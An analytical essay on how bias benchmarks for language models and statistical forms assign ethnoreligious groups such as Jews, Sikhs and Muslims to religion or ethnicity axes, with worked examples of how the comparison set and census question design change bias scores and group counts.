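Barikeri and colleagues compared groups only in pairs. They used two pairs for religion (Jews and Christians, Muslims and Christians) and one each for race (Black people and white people), gender, and sexual orientation, and included no other religious or racial groups. They searched Reddit for comments that linked the first group in a pair to a negative stereotype. They then replaced that group's name with the second group's and compared the probabilities a language model assigned to the two versions.

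Barikeri and colleagues wanted terms that refer to each group unambiguously, but their terms for Muslims include "arabs". One comment they print as an example of religious bias is about Arabs and terrorism and does not mention Islam. Replacing "arabs" with "christians" in such a comment treats the two as alternatives, although many Arabs are Christians. The stereotypes for Jews include "hook-nose", which describes appearance, not faith. The researchers concluded that DialoGPT, an early conversational model, was biased with respect to religious groups. For Muslims, their data cannot separate that bias from bias against Arabs.

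### Missing definitions and reasons

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two datasets about gender and occupations, using an approach from the social sciences for checking whether a test measures what its makers intend. They found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear statement of what was being measured, and that they relied on ambiguous ideas and unstated assumptions about stereotyping.

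StereoSet lists terms under "race" without defining the word, so readers cannot tell whether the absence of Jews is an error or a deliberate choice. If race means ethnic group, Jews and Sikhs belong on the list and "Ukraine" does not. If it means country of origin, "Arab" does not belong.

According to Parrish and colleagues, Blodgett and colleagues also argue that a bias measure should compare comparable groups. One CrowS-Pairs item fails to do this because it compares a disability with a race. Its first sentence claims that mentally ill people love to torture people, and its second makes the same claim about white people. A model that prefers the first sentence may have absorbed a prejudice about mental illness, but its associations with white people also affect the result. A dataset that compares Arabs with Christians has the same weakness.

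Designers seldom give reasons for their racial categories. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, analysed 60 papers published between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing. Few explained how they chose their racial categories, and fewer justified the choice. The papers used different ideas of what race is, and some used more than one within a single analysis. For instance, a paper can describe race as a product of society in its introduction and then treat it as a fixed personal trait in its equations.

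Abdu and colleagues found that the categories often resembled those in law, much as CrowS-Pairs and BBQ based theirs on the EEOC's list. They concluded that the values of academic computer science had influenced the categories just as much. Their sample covers one conference and ends in 2020, so it cannot show whether later work improved.

A more recent survey suggests that documentation still varies. Zhang and colleagues found 137 candidate fairness datasets for language models and kept the 16 that met several conditions, including a documented set of labels and a reproducible account of how the designers made the data. The other 121 did not all lack documentation, since a dataset could also be excluded for unrelated reasons, such as fairness being only a minor part of its purpose. Zhang and colleagues also note that most fairness datasets exist only in English.

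### Categories for other regions

HolisticBias, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ all reflect the United States. Nangia et al. (CrowS-Pairs) and Parrish et al. (BBQ) warn that a good score on their datasets is no evidence about bias in other cultures.

In *Out of Sight Out of Mind*, Elsafoury and Hartmann (2025) list 270 marginalised and 60 dominant groups across the US, the UK, Germany, Egypt and 21 other Arab countries. They criticise an earlier study for testing models in Arabic with the same racial and religious groups it had used for the US and France. Their own dataset uses ethnic and religious groups that vary by country, taken from a database on minority rights. It also includes refugee groups for Egypt and Germany only, taken from the UN refugee agency.

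A group's social position can differ between regions. BBQ treats Muslims as targets of prejudice, which makes sense for the US. Most Egyptians, however, are Sunni Muslims, and Elsafoury and Hartmann describe Shia Muslims there as a marginalised minority. A single "Muslim" label for Egypt would combine the majority with this minority.

It can also be hard to decide which groups count as marginalised. Elsafoury and Hartmann distinguish groups that are small from groups that lack power. The Alawites, a religious minority in Syria, were the ruling elite from the 1970s until December 2024, while Black South Africans were a majority under apartheid but had little power. However, the researchers took their ethnic and religious groups from the minority-rights database, which defines minorities by size alone. Their study therefore counts Germany's 50,000 Danes as a minority, even though Elsafoury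 and Hartmann say that Danes there are not marginalised.

Elsafoury and Hartmann tested 23 models by inserting the names of the groups into 74 templates, half of them toxic, and by using a second set of sentences about occupations. Models in English and German showed more bias against many marginalised groups than against dominant ones. Arabic models that fill in missing words showed high bias against both marginalised and dominant groups on religion and ethnicity. Elsafoury and Hartmann suspect that these models had learned from text translated from English. Scores were also worse in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Adapting a dataset to a region therefore takes more than a regional list of groups, because the language of the templates also affects the scores.

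In *KoBBQ* (2024), Jin, Kim and colleagues adapted BBQ for South Korea. They sorted the original templates into those that worked in Korea as they were, those that needed a different target group, and those with no Korean equivalent, which they removed. They then wrote templates for new categories, including home region within Korea, family structure and educational background. Translating BBQ word for word would have kept stereotypes that few Koreans hold and missed prejudice between Korean regions.

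### Four ways to handle an overlapping term

A designer can put each term on one axis, list it on two, give each item several labels, or build a separate dataset for one group.

The simplest rule is to put each term on a single axis, so that every term has one comparison set and each group counts once in the totals. This is also easier for annotators. When Nangia and colleagues let workers choose several tags per sentence, the tags became much less reliable, so the researchers settled on one. The drawback is that some prejudices, such as the loyalty stereotype in BBQ, do not fit the chosen axis.

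Detailed labels can help researchers regroup overlapping terms. Parrish and colleagues labelled each BBQ template with the stereotype it tests, the groups that stereotype targets and a source that documents the harm. A researcher who regards greed as an ethnic stereotype about Jews can therefore analyse those templates separately from the rest of the religion category. This is harder with CrowS-Pairs because its tags identify only the broad type of bias.

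Listing a term on two axes gives it a second comparison set, and how much extra work this takes depends on the dataset's format. Each HolisticBias sentence contains one descriptor, so the same 780 sentences for "Jewish" could be used on both axes. The term would be compared with 38 other descriptors on the religion axis and with 30 on the race and ethnicity axis. The choice of axis would therefore affect any score that compares descriptors within an axis, such as Smith and colleagues' measure of likelihood.

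BBQ puts two groups in every question, so its designers would have to write and validate new stories that pair Jews with ethnic groups. To validate the existing templates, they had five people answer a sample question from each version, and they rewrote a template unless at least four gave the intended answer. Most categories have 25 templates, so adding a second axis for even a few groups would take substantial work.

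Dataset designers can give each item several labels, as Halevy and colleagues did with antisemitic incidents. This suits annotated data and keeps information that a single label would discard, but Nangia and colleagues' experience suggests that annotators will disagree more about which labels apply.

A designer can avoid asking for several tags by keeping every annotator's single vote. The sentence about Chinese people, with three votes for race and two for nationality, would then count as 0.6 of an item under race and 0.4 under nationality. The weights add up to one, so no sentence counts twice. With five annotators the weights are rough, since one changed vote moves 0.2 of an item from one axis to another. They also measure how annotators read a sentence, which may differ from how members of the group would read it.

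A separate dataset for one group removes the need to fit its stereotypes into a shared format. In *A Group-Specific Approach to NLP for Hate Speech Detection*, Halevy (2023) argues that each group has its own stereotypes, code words and history of persecution, which a general system tends to miss. Halevy proposes a list of 14 stereotypes for testing language models for antisemitism. No single axis would hold all 14, because some are religious, such as the claim that Jews killed Jesus, while others concern money, appearance or loyalty to Israel. Two concern race and would be unlikely to appear in a general list: that all Jews are white, and that a Jewish person of colour must be a convert.

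Halevy also tested whether group-specific knowledge helps detect hate speech. The test used 4,630 tweets, 380 of which annotators had labelled antisemitic. The tweets came from users of a triple-parenthesis symbol that antisemites put around names to mark people as Jewish. Halevy built a database of 618 entries about antisemitic events, people, publications and slurs. When a tweet contained a term from the database, a program added the matching description to the text before a classifier processed it.

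F1 scores rose by 6% to 20%, but this is weak evidence for the method. Each test set contained only about 76 antisemitic tweets, and Halevy acknowledges that the data is too small for strong statistical conclusions. Halevy also prints nine tweets that a classifier caught only with the database. Eight of them have no description attached, so the classifier cannot have recognised them by looking up facts about them. Training on the other descriptions may have helped, or the improvement may be partly chance.

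The approach also takes a lot of work to extend. Halevy notes that there are thousands of groups and combinations of groups, too many for an organisation to study equally, and that antisemitic language changes fast enough to require frequent updates. Sharing software between projects would reduce the work, but somebody would still have to research each group's history, and small groups such as the Druze would probably be covered last.

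A separate dataset still needs a comparison set. To test whether a model associates Jews with power, Halevy suggests checking whether words like "powerful" are closer to "Jewish" than to "white", "person" or "Christian". "White" belongs to a race axis, "Christian" to a religion axis and "person" to neither, and each comparison could give a different answer. A designer with limited resources could keep a general benchmark for comparisons between groups and add a short group-specific list of stereotypes, such as dual loyalty, that a shared template cannot express.

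## How placement changes a bias score

Many bias scores compare a model's treatment of one group with its treatment of a set of other groups. Moving "Jewish" from religion to ethnicity replaces that whole set, so the group's score can change even though the model hasn't changed.

### How pairs become a group's score

Every item in UnQover, a dataset of unanswerable questions by Li and colleagues, pairs two names. The smallest measurement is a model's preference between the two names in one sentence. To calculate it, the researchers give the model four versions of the item, using both orders of the names and asking both the original question and its negation for each order.

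Their own illustration uses first names. The text is "Gerald lives in the same city with Jennifer", and one of the tested models gave these probabilities:

| Question | Name that comes first | Gerald | Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was a hunter? | Gerald | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Who was a hunter? | Jennifer | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Who can never be a hunter? | Gerald | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Who can never be a hunter? | Jennifer | 0.12 | 0.86 |

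For the first question, the model favoured whichever name came second. A researcher who looked only at the first row would conclude that it associates hunting with Jennifer. Averaging over both orders removes this effect, and subtracting the result for the negated question removes any preference for a name that has nothing to do with hunting:

preference for a name = average probability for "who was" − average probability for "who can never be"

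pairwise score = ½ × (preference for Gerald − preference for Jennifer)

Gerald's preference is 0.40 − 0.235, or 0.165. Jennifer's is 0.59 − 0.74, or −0.15. The pairwise score is therefore about 0.16, so the model associates hunting with Gerald. (Li and colleagues print 0.31, which is the difference before halving.)

For religions and ethnicities, the researchers replace hunting with negative attributes, so a higher score means worse treatment. A group's score is its average pairwise score across all other groups on the axis, all templates and all attributes. "Jewish" is paired with ten other religions in 7,000 items and with 14 other ethnicities in 9,800. Both axes use the same templates, so the two sets of items differ mainly in the other group in the sentence.

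Each pairwise score counts toward one group's score and, with the sign reversed, toward the other's, so the scores of all groups on an axis add up to zero. If a model associated all 11 religions equally strongly with crime, every religion would score zero and the model would look fair.

Scores from different axes also can't be compared. In one model, "Muslim" scores 0.04 among the religions and "Arab" scores 0.02 among the ethnicities. We can't conclude that the model treats Muslims worse than Arabs, because no item compares the two groups.

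### The same group on two axes

An invented example shows how much the comparison set can affect a bias score. Suppose each group has a fixed negative association in a model, between 0 and 1, and the pairwise score is the difference between two groups' associations. The association for "Jewish" is 0.4.

| Axis | Other groups | "Jewish" minus each group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.2, +0.2, +0.3 | +0.1 |
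| Ethnicity | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, +0.2 | −0.1 |

The model appears biased against Jews on the religion axis but appears to favour them on the ethnicity axis. The association is 0.4 in both rows, but the other religions average 0.3 and the other ethnicities average 0.5.

The real rankings of "Jewish" follow this pattern weakly, as it is closer to the negative end among religions than among ethnicities. Li and colleagues publish full scores for one model, RoBERTa, in two versions. In the version trained on questions about Wikipedia articles, counting from the negative end, "Jewish" ranks third of 11 religions, with a score of 0.02, and eighth of 15 ethnicities, with a score just below zero. In the version trained on questions about news articles, it ranks fifth among the religions and twelfth among the ethnicities.

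These differences are small. The largest score for either version of RoBERTa is 0.04. The researchers also count how often a model leans towards each group, regardless of the size of the preference. The split was close to even in the Wikipedia version, where the model linked the negative attribute to "Jewish" in about 58% of comparisons with other religions and about 46% of comparisons with other ethnicities, assuming few ties.

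The lists also give some groups more weight than others. Five of the ten religious labels compared with "Jewish" are Christian: "Christian", "Catholic", "Protestant", "Orthodox" and "Mormon", so half of the Jewish score on this axis comes from comparisons with Christians. "Orthodox" on its own could also mean Orthodox Jewish. The ethnicity list contains "White", "Caucasian" and "European", as well as "Black", "African" and "African-American". If the designers had merged the near-synonyms, the score for "Jewish" would probably have changed.

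In real models, unlike in the example, a group's association may also vary with context. A model may treat "Jewish" as a religion beside "Catholic" and as an ethnicity beside "European". The two scores would then differ partly because the word has two senses. Li and colleagues' published averages cannot separate this effect from the effect of the comparison set.

### A score for a whole axis

Likelihood Bias, one of the measures that Smith and colleagues use with HolisticBias, gives each axis a single score. It is based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a sentence is under a language model. For each pair of descriptors on the axis, the researchers test statistically whether sentences with one descriptor tend to have higher perplexity than sentences with the other. Likelihood Bias is the share of pairs that show a statistically significant difference.

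Suppose an axis has five terms, which make ten pairs, and the test finds a difference in four of them, so Likelihood Bias is 40%. A designer then adds a sixth term that differs from all five. Nine of the 15 pairs now differ, so Likelihood Bias rises to 60%, even though the model treats the original five terms as before. If the new term had differed from none of them, the figure would have fallen to 27%.

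A single addition matters less on a long axis. The race and ethnicity axis in HolisticBias has 30 descriptors, which form 435 pairs. If 60% of these pairs differed, adding "Jewish" would create 30 more pairs and move the figure to somewhere between 56% and 63%. Adding "Jewish" and the four descriptors for Jewish denominations and movements would create 160 new pairs, more than a quarter of the new total. Moving a family of related terms can therefore noticeably change the score of even a long axis.

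The makeup of the lists also complicates comparisons between axes. Using sentences such as "I love Filipino people", Smith and colleagues measured a Likelihood Bias of 38% for nationality and 78% for "characteristics" in GPT-2, an early language model. In the chatbot BlenderBot 2.0, the figures were 54% and 75%. The researchers interpret a higher figure as a larger difference in how a model treats the descriptors on an axis. But the nationality terms are all of one kind, while "characteristics" ranges from "in the Army" to "asylum-seeking" and "half-timer". Some of the gap between the two axes probably comes from grouping such different phrases.

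Likelihood Bias also does not show the direction of a bias. Smith and colleagues define bias as any difference between groups, including harmless ones, so a high figure for religion could mean that a model favours Jews, that it disfavours them, or only that "Hasidic" is a rare word. Moving a term to another axis changes the figures for both axes, but the changes do not show whether anyone is worse off.

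### Who counts as the contrast to a Jew

Some datasets compare a group with a few chosen alternatives instead of a whole axis. One is WinoSemitism, a dataset for measuring antisemitism in language models, which Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) present in *GPT is Not an Annotator*. In late 2023 they surveyed 203 Jewish adults, most of them white, American and Ashkenazi, about stereotypes of Jews. Annotators extracted the stereotypes from the written answers, and a program inserted them into pairs of sentences such as "All Jews are greedy" and "All Christians are greedy".

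The dataset has 58,816 pairs. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the antisemitic sentence the higher probability, so 50 is neutral. All 20 models scored above 50, ranging from 58.66 to 76.75 with a mean of 69.03. The largest has only about seven billion parameters, and all are much weaker than current models.

Each sentence about Jews is paired with one that uses "Christian", "secular", "atheist" or "nonreligious" instead. The last three words describe people with no religion or little interest in one. Many Jews are secular, so they belong to both groups when a pair contrasts Jews with secular people. Felkner and colleagues say the contrasting sentences apply the stereotypes to non-Jews, which is true of "Christian" in its religious sense but not of "secular".

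A pair with "secular" therefore tests whether a model links greed more strongly to the word "Jews" than to a phrase for people who are not religious, which is narrower than comparing Jews with non-Jews. The result is still useful because antisemitic text usually names Jews. But the contrast treats being Jewish as a religious position that a person gives up by becoming secular, which excludes the ethnic sense of "Jewish".

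Atheists are not a neutral reference group either. In the Wikipedia version of RoBERTa that Li and colleagues tested, "Atheist" scored 0.04, as negative as "Muslim" and more negative than "Jewish". If a model has also learned strong stereotypes about atheists, comparing Jews with them will make its antisemitism look milder. Felkner and colleagues define bias as different treatment of a marginalised group relative to a dominant one. In the United States, Christians fit the role of dominant group much better than atheists do.

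The program chose two of the four contrasts at random for each antisemitic sentence. If all four were equally likely, about a quarter of the pairs compare Jews with Christians. The published results combine all four contrasts, so very different patterns could produce the mean of 69.03. A score of 54 against Christians and 74 against the other three would give about that mean, as would 84 against Christians and 64 against the others. The first pattern would suggest that a model applies stereotypes to Jews and Christians almost equally, while the second would suggest a strong bias against Jews compared with Christians.

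Felkner and colleagues did test a change to another part of the dataset. They had GPT-3.5 extract the stereotypes from the survey answers and kept the method and the contrasts the same. The original scores predicted the new ones only moderately well, accounting for 73% of the variation. Anyone with the data could run a similar test of the contrasts without new sentences, by calculating a separate score for each of the four.

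The contrast matters most for sentences about Israel, Palestine and Zionism, where scores were in the mid-to-high nineties. More Jews than atheists have family or cultural ties to Israel, so a model can learn part of this association from accurate text. Another group with ties to a foreign country would be a better contrast, as with the loyalty stereotype in BBQ. Felkner and colleagues received few survey answers about particular groups of Jews, and they treat the results for these groups and for Israel as anecdotal. The same caution applies to their average of 84.34 for Jewish women.

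### Contrasts and baselines in newer tests

In *MIRAGE*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) designed a test of anti-Muslim bias with 1,200 prompts. Each prompt has five versions, one each mentioning a Muslim, a Christian, a Jew, a Hindu and a secular person. Some prompts ask a model to continue a story, and others ask it to judge a loan application, a job candidate, a refugee claim or a flagged post. Mohammad and Sheikh label the numerical results in this preliminary paper as placeholders, so it does not yet show how biased any model is.

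The design allows a wider range of contrasts than WinoSemitism does. A researcher could compare Muslims with each of the other four groups, and could also compare Hindus with Christians to see how much a model's answers vary between groups that are not the main subject of the test. But all of the contrasts are between religions. The design does not include Arab Christians, for example, who would help distinguish hostility to Islam from hostility to Arabs.

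In some prompts, the name changes along with the religion. Mohammad and Sheikh give the example of "Tariq Hassan, a Muslim software engineer from Toronto". Replacing him with a Christian who has a typically Christian name also changes the apparent ethnicity. The researchers avoid this in their story prompts, which use only a phrase such as "a Muslim man". If a model were biased only in the prompts with names, ethnic associations would be a likely cause.

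Mohammad and Sheikh's main measure for decisions is the average absolute difference between a Muslim's score and a matched person's score. Because absolute differences are never negative, random variation alone will push this average above zero. Suppose a model gives each job candidate 3 or 4 points with equal probability, whatever the candidate's religion. Half of all matched pairs will differ by one point, so the average difference will be half a point even though the model is fair. They also plan to report a signed difference, which would average zero in this case.

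*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for results on newer models. The researchers told 20 language models about a person who had belonged to one religion all their life and felt drawn to another, and asked for each model's thoughts. The test covered 14 religious categories, including Jewish, Sikh, atheist and agnostic, and all 182 possible changes from one to another. GPT 5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). It was also one of the tested models, but its ratings agreed closely with those of six human raters on a sample of 28 answers.

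The researchers use several reference points, and the choice affects how the results look. Relative to the middle of the scale, the models on average encouraged people to become atheists, but they encouraged joining the Catholic Church even more, so they look less supportive of becoming an atheist when Catholicism is the reference. Most other groups also look disfavoured against Catholicism because it was one of the most favoured religions in the study. Most would look favoured if the reference were Jehovah's Witnesses.

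Although the middle of the scale is fixed, the score still depends partly on which categories are in the comparison set. The score for joining Judaism is an average over people who come from 13 other religious categories, so adding more Christian denominations would give Christians more weight. Israelsen and colleagues left out two such categories, Eastern Orthodox and historically Black Protestant churches, for this reason.

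On average, the models encouraged joining and leaving Judaism about equally. They favoured Sikhism more clearly, encouraging people to join it more than to leave it. These results cover only the religious side of both identities. A person who leaves Judaism may remain ethnically Jewish, and at least one model may have taken such ties into account. When a Jew was considering joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of "an enormous identity and community change". It also criticised the Witnesses, so the response's strongly discouraging rating is weak evidence of how the model views Judaism.

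Israelsen and colleagues do not call these differences bias. Some religions, such as the Druze faith, do not accept converts, so a model that discourages someone from trying to join would be describing a real obstacle. Averages over the 20 models also hide differences between them. Buddhism looks balanced overall, but GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it and Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favoured it. Companies have since released newer models, which may have different preferences.

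### Predictions about people

In studies of people, the comparison set often depends on how researchers divide the population. A review summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found 14 different racial classification schemes in papers on algorithmic fairness. Some papers compare Black people with white people, and others compare Black people with everyone else. The gaps these two kinds of paper report are not directly comparable, because Asian and Latino people may be included in only one of them.

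A new classification can also change who is in the group. A woman who was born in Turkey and now has only German citizenship belongs to the minority group if a researcher sorts people by migration, but to the comparison group if the researcher sorts them by nationality. Jaime and Kern (2024), in *Ethnic Classifications in Algorithmic Fairness*, measured the effect of such choices using 2018 data from a large German household survey.

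Jaime and Kern trained models to predict whether a person had a high income, was registered as unemployed, had private health insurance, or lived in a household that was paying off a loan. The models used information such as age, sex, education and region. They were trained on three quarters of the data and tested on the rest, and this was repeated ten times with different random splits. Jaime and Kern then divided the people in the test data into a minority and a majority in five ways. No model used any of these classifications, so the predictions were the same under all five.

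The table shows each model's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of actual cases it identified and the share of non-cases it correctly ruled out. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Minority group | People in survey | High income | Unemployed | Private insurance | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, for comparison | | 0.78 | 0.839 | 0.724 | 0.582 |
| Moved to Germany | 8,154 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.641 | 0.540 |
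| Moved to Germany or had a parent who did | 9,985 | 0.740 | 0.755 | 0.668 | 0.552 |
| Nationality other than German | 6,401 | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.600 | 0.524 |
| First or second citizenship other than German | 7,423 | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.656 | 0.533 |
| Recruited through the survey's migrant samples | 7,259 | 0.746 | 0.732 | 0.672 | 0.500 |

Under every classification, all four models were less accurate for the minority than for people overall. The size of the difference depended on the classification. Switching from the migrant samples to nationality could double the income model's scores on common measures of unfairness. Nationality gave the most extreme results for income, unemployment and insurance. The migrant samples gave the most extreme results for loans, probably because unusually few people in them were paying off a loan.

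A small change in the definition of the nationality group also affected the results. Counting a second citizenship added about 1,000 people and, for private insurance, considerably reduced the difference in how often the model missed actual cases. People with German and another citizenship may have been easier for the model to classify than people with only a foreign nationality, so including them would have narrowed the gap.

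The overlap between the five groups helps explain the results. The same 5,246 people belong to all five groups. Another 891 count as a minority only because a parent moved to Germany, and a study based on nationality would put them in the majority. Jaime and Kern found large disparities both among people whom several classifications count as migrants and among people who appear only in the groups based on migration background. A narrow definition can therefore produce the largest gap and still miss some of the people for whom a model performs badly.

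An auditor who uses a fixed threshold could approve or reject the same model depending on the definition. Under the four-fifths rule, a common test in US employment law, the selection rate for a group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. Suppose a system selects 30% of the majority. If it selects 25% of people with a migration background, the ratio is 83% and the system passes. If it selects 23% of foreign nationals, the ratio is 77% and it fails. (The majority's own rate would also shift slightly with the definition, which this example ignores.)

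Jaime and Kern recommend using both narrow and broad definitions and explaining why each suits the setting. Nationality is a good choice where an institution treats citizens and foreigners differently. A landlord who rejects applicants with foreign-sounding names is unlikely to know their citizenship, so a broader definition fits better. Jaime and Kern list religion as one dimension of ethnicity, but none of their five classifications uses it, so a German Muslim with German-born parents and no other citizenship would count as part of the majority in all five.

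### Comparisons that survive a change of axis

Comparisons between two named groups are the most robust. In the invented example, "Jewish" has an association 0.2 lower than the group at 0.6, whether a designer calls that group a religion or an ethnicity. Likewise, the test behind Likelihood Bias gives the same result for "Jewish" and "Catholic" however many other terms are on the axis. If researchers publish results for each pair, rather than only an average, readers can choose a different comparison set and recalculate the average.

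If each group has a fixed association, two groups also keep the same order on every axis that includes both. For example, if "Jewish" scores lower than "Muslim" on one of these axes, it will score lower on the others. A group's rank on an axis can still change when a designer adds or removes another group. The order of two groups can change if a model's association with a word depends on the words beside it, which researchers can check by comparing the results for individual pairs.

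Raw rates do not need a comparison set. The association of 0.4 in the example is the same on both axes, and so is the share of a model's answers about Jews that contain a stereotype. Raw rates also help researchers interpret changes between models. Suppose the association for "Jewish" stays at 0.4 in a new model, but the average for the other religions rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The new model treats Jews no better and other religions worse, but the relative score falls from +0.1 to −0.1, which looks like an improvement.

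A very large gap can remain after many changes to the comparison set. Israelsen and colleagues recount a 2021 study by Abid, Farooqi and Zou, in which 66% of GPT-3's completions about Muslims involved violence, compared with between 5% and 15% for the other religious groups. Any average of those groups would leave a gap of at least 51 percentage points. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) lists four studies from 2020 to 2025 that found a disproportionate association between Islam and violence, so the finding does not depend on a single dataset. But a comparison with other religions cannot show whether GPT-3 would have treated Arabs, or another ethnic group, the same way.

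When a group of people is compared with a new set of groups, its raw error rate still applies only if its members stay the same. Jaime and Kern's five classifications also changed who counted as a migrant, so no single accuracy figure for "migrants" applies to all five. Under every classification, however, the models were less accurate for the minority in all four tasks. An auditor could report that finding with the range of gaps, which for income is 0.034 to 0.082 below overall accuracy.

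## How category choices change who is counted

The size of a group is the denominator of its error rate, and a group that belongs on two axes has more than one possible size. Suppose ten people call themselves Jewish on a form that asks for religion and ethnicity separately. Six give "Jewish" as their religion only, one gives it as her ethnicity only, and three give it as both. The religion count is 9 and the ethnicity count is 4. Together they make 13, because three people appear in both counts, so a researcher has to subtract the overlap:

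people = religion count + ethnicity count − people in both

If a dataset's documentation reports only that 9 people gave Jewish as their religion and 4 gave it as their ethnicity, readers can't work out that 10 people gave at least one. The total could be anywhere from 9, if everyone who gave the ethnicity also gave the religion, to 13, if nobody gave both.

### Jews and Sikhs in the 2021 census

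The 2021 census of England and Wales asked about both religion and ethnic group, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has published the overlap for Jews and for Sikhs.

| "Jewish" or "Sikh" given as | Invented example | Jewish | Sikh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion only | 6 | 219,160 | 426,230 |
| Ethnic group only | 1 | 16,030 | 1,725 |
| Both | 3 | 52,165 | 97,910 |
| Religion count | 9 | 271,325 | 524,140 |
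| Ethnicity count | 4 | 68,195 | 99,635 |
| Sum of the two counts | 13 | 339,520 | 623,775 |
| People | 10 | 287,360 | 525,865 |

(The Jewish column is off by five because of rounding.) A researcher with only the religion answers would miss about one in 18 Jews and one in 300 Sikhs. With only the ethnicity answers, they would miss about three quarters of the Jews and four fifths of the Sikhs.

The design of the form explains part of this difference. Only the religion question has tick-boxes for the two words, so under ethnic group a person has to choose a box such as "Any other ethnic group" and write the word in. For this reason, the Jewish Chronicle advised caution about the figures, which might seem to weaken the case for treating Jews as an ethnic group. The religion question also covers any religion a person identifies with, whether or not they believe or practise, so a secular Jew can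 tick "Jewish" there. The ethnicity count of 68,195 is therefore probably well below the number of people who consider themselves ethnically Jewish.

The religion question is voluntary, and 6% of the population skipped it. Anyone who left it blank and did not write "Jewish" under ethnic group is missing from both counts of Jewish people, even if they call themselves Jewish in daily life.

Two thirds of the people who gave "Jewish" only as their ethnicity said they had no religion, and 8% ticked "Christian". Among those aged 16 and over, 73% had a qualification above school level, compared with 46% of those who gave "Jewish" only as their religion and 62% of those who gave it as both. An auditor who used the ethnicity field to identify Jews when testing a hiring system would therefore have a better-qualified sample than one who used the religion field, and could find a smaller disadvantage.

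Very few people identify as ethnically Sikh but report no religion. ONS figures show that 1,725 people gave "Sikh" as their ethnicity but not their religion, and 12.5% of them, or about 215, said they had no religion. The equivalent number for Jews is nearly 10,800. More than half of the 1,725 did not answer the religion question, so some of them may also be former believers. Even so, a religion field misses far fewer Sikhs than Jews, so a rule that treats all ethnoreligious groups alike will not be equally accurate for each.

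Growth rates also depend on which count is used. Between 2011 and 2021, the number of people who identified as Jewish by religion rose by 3%, the number who did so by ethnicity rose by 102%, and the number who did either rose by 5.7%. More Jews may have come to see themselves as an ethnic group, or more may simply have been willing to type an extra word (89% of census returns in 2021 were online). These counts can't show which explanation is right.

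Most datasets use a few broad ethnic groups, which split up the people who wrote "Jewish" as their ethnicity. About half wrote it under "White", 46% under "Any other ethnic group", and most of the rest under "Mixed". Two siblings who both wrote "Jewish" could therefore be counted in different groups in a comparison between white people and minorities.

### Proposals for ethnic tick-boxes

Campaigners want public bodies to offer "Jewish" and "Sikh" as ethnic groups. Several Sikh organisations pressed for a tick-box in the 2021 census and failed, according to the Religion Media Centre's *Census data shows Sikhs are healthier*. In December 2024 the Labour MP Preet Kaur Gill introduced the *Public Body Ethnicity Data (Inclusion of Jewish and Sikh Categories) Bill*. It would require public bodies that collect ethnicity data for delivering services to include both options. Her main argument to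 the House of Commons, reported in BBC News's *MP wants better Jewish and Sikh ethnicity data*, was that public bodies sometimes record Jews and Sikhs as religious groups but that this data was "never used" to inform policymakers.

The Government Statistical Service (2025), which recommends standard questions for official surveys, asked the public which ethnic groups it should add. It received 1,433 responses and requests for more than 180 groups. Officials scored each request on how much the data was needed and whether existing questions already supplied a good substitute. In October 2026 they announced that the few to pass included Jewish, Sikh, Kurdish, Latin American, Somali, Ukrainian, and separate options for Gypsies and Irish Travellers. Researchers will next test whether the public finds these options acceptable, but groups that pass that stage may still not get a tick-box. The service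 plans to publish the new standard in spring 2027.

Other authorities have acted sooner. Birmingham's city council voted to add Jewish and Sikh ethnic categories to its data collection, according to Jewish News (*Birmingham city council to include Jewish and Sikh ethnicities for data collection*). California's legislature passed a bill to let people record a Jewish identity on state forms, according to ABC News (*California lawmakers pass bill allowing people to identify their Jewish ancestry*, 2026).

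Opponents have also used the census figures. The Network of Sikh Organisations (2023), in *Credibility of Sikh Federation UK shattered*, argued that only 0.3% of British Sikhs accept that they are a distinct ethnic group. That figure counts only the 1,725 people who gave "Sikh" as their ethnicity but not as their religion. It leaves out the 97,910 who gave both, although campaigners such as Gill say that Sikhs are both a religious and an ethnic group. Including them raises the share to 19%, and it would probably be higher if the form had a Sikh tick box under ethnicity.

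Adding a Sikh box would also change the counts of other groups. The census allows only one answer to the ethnicity question, so a Sikh who now ticks "Indian" would have to choose between "Indian" and "Sikh", and the Indian count could fall even if the population stayed the same. The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) told the consultation that extra options are not enough and asked for a review of the whole standard from first principles.

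### Descriptors in training text

Language models learn from text, so researchers also count how often that text mentions each group. *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) does this for the descriptors in HolisticBias, using four English collections that developers commonly used for training. For each descriptor, it reports the share of documents that contain it at least once, so a page that uses "Jewish" fifty times counts the same as a page that uses it once.

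The researchers then averaged the shares over the four collections, weighted by number of documents. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, supplies 642 million of the 665 million documents, so the average almost entirely reflects Common Crawl. The collections date from 2023 or earlier, so the results do not cover newer data.

| Religion axis | Share of documents | Race and ethnicity axis | Share of documents |
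|---|---|---|---|
| christian | 3.35% | white | 8.71% |
| religious | 2.99% | black | 7.76% |
| spiritual | 2.00% | european | 4.73% |
| catholic | 1.62% | african | 2.35% |
| jewish | 1.35% | asian | 1.59% |
| muslim | 1.16% | latin | 1.43% |
| secular | 0.53% | arab | 0.88% |
| hindu | 0.37% | indigenous | 0.79% |
| buddhist | 0.35% | african-american | 0.42% |
| methodist | 0.35% | hispanic | 0.38% |

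"Jewish" ranks fifth on the religion axis. HolisticBias lists the term only on that axis, so it is missing from the race and ethnicity column, even though more documents contain "jewish" than "arab". It would have ranked seventh there. "Sikh" is in neither column, so its share on the religion axis is at most 0.35%.

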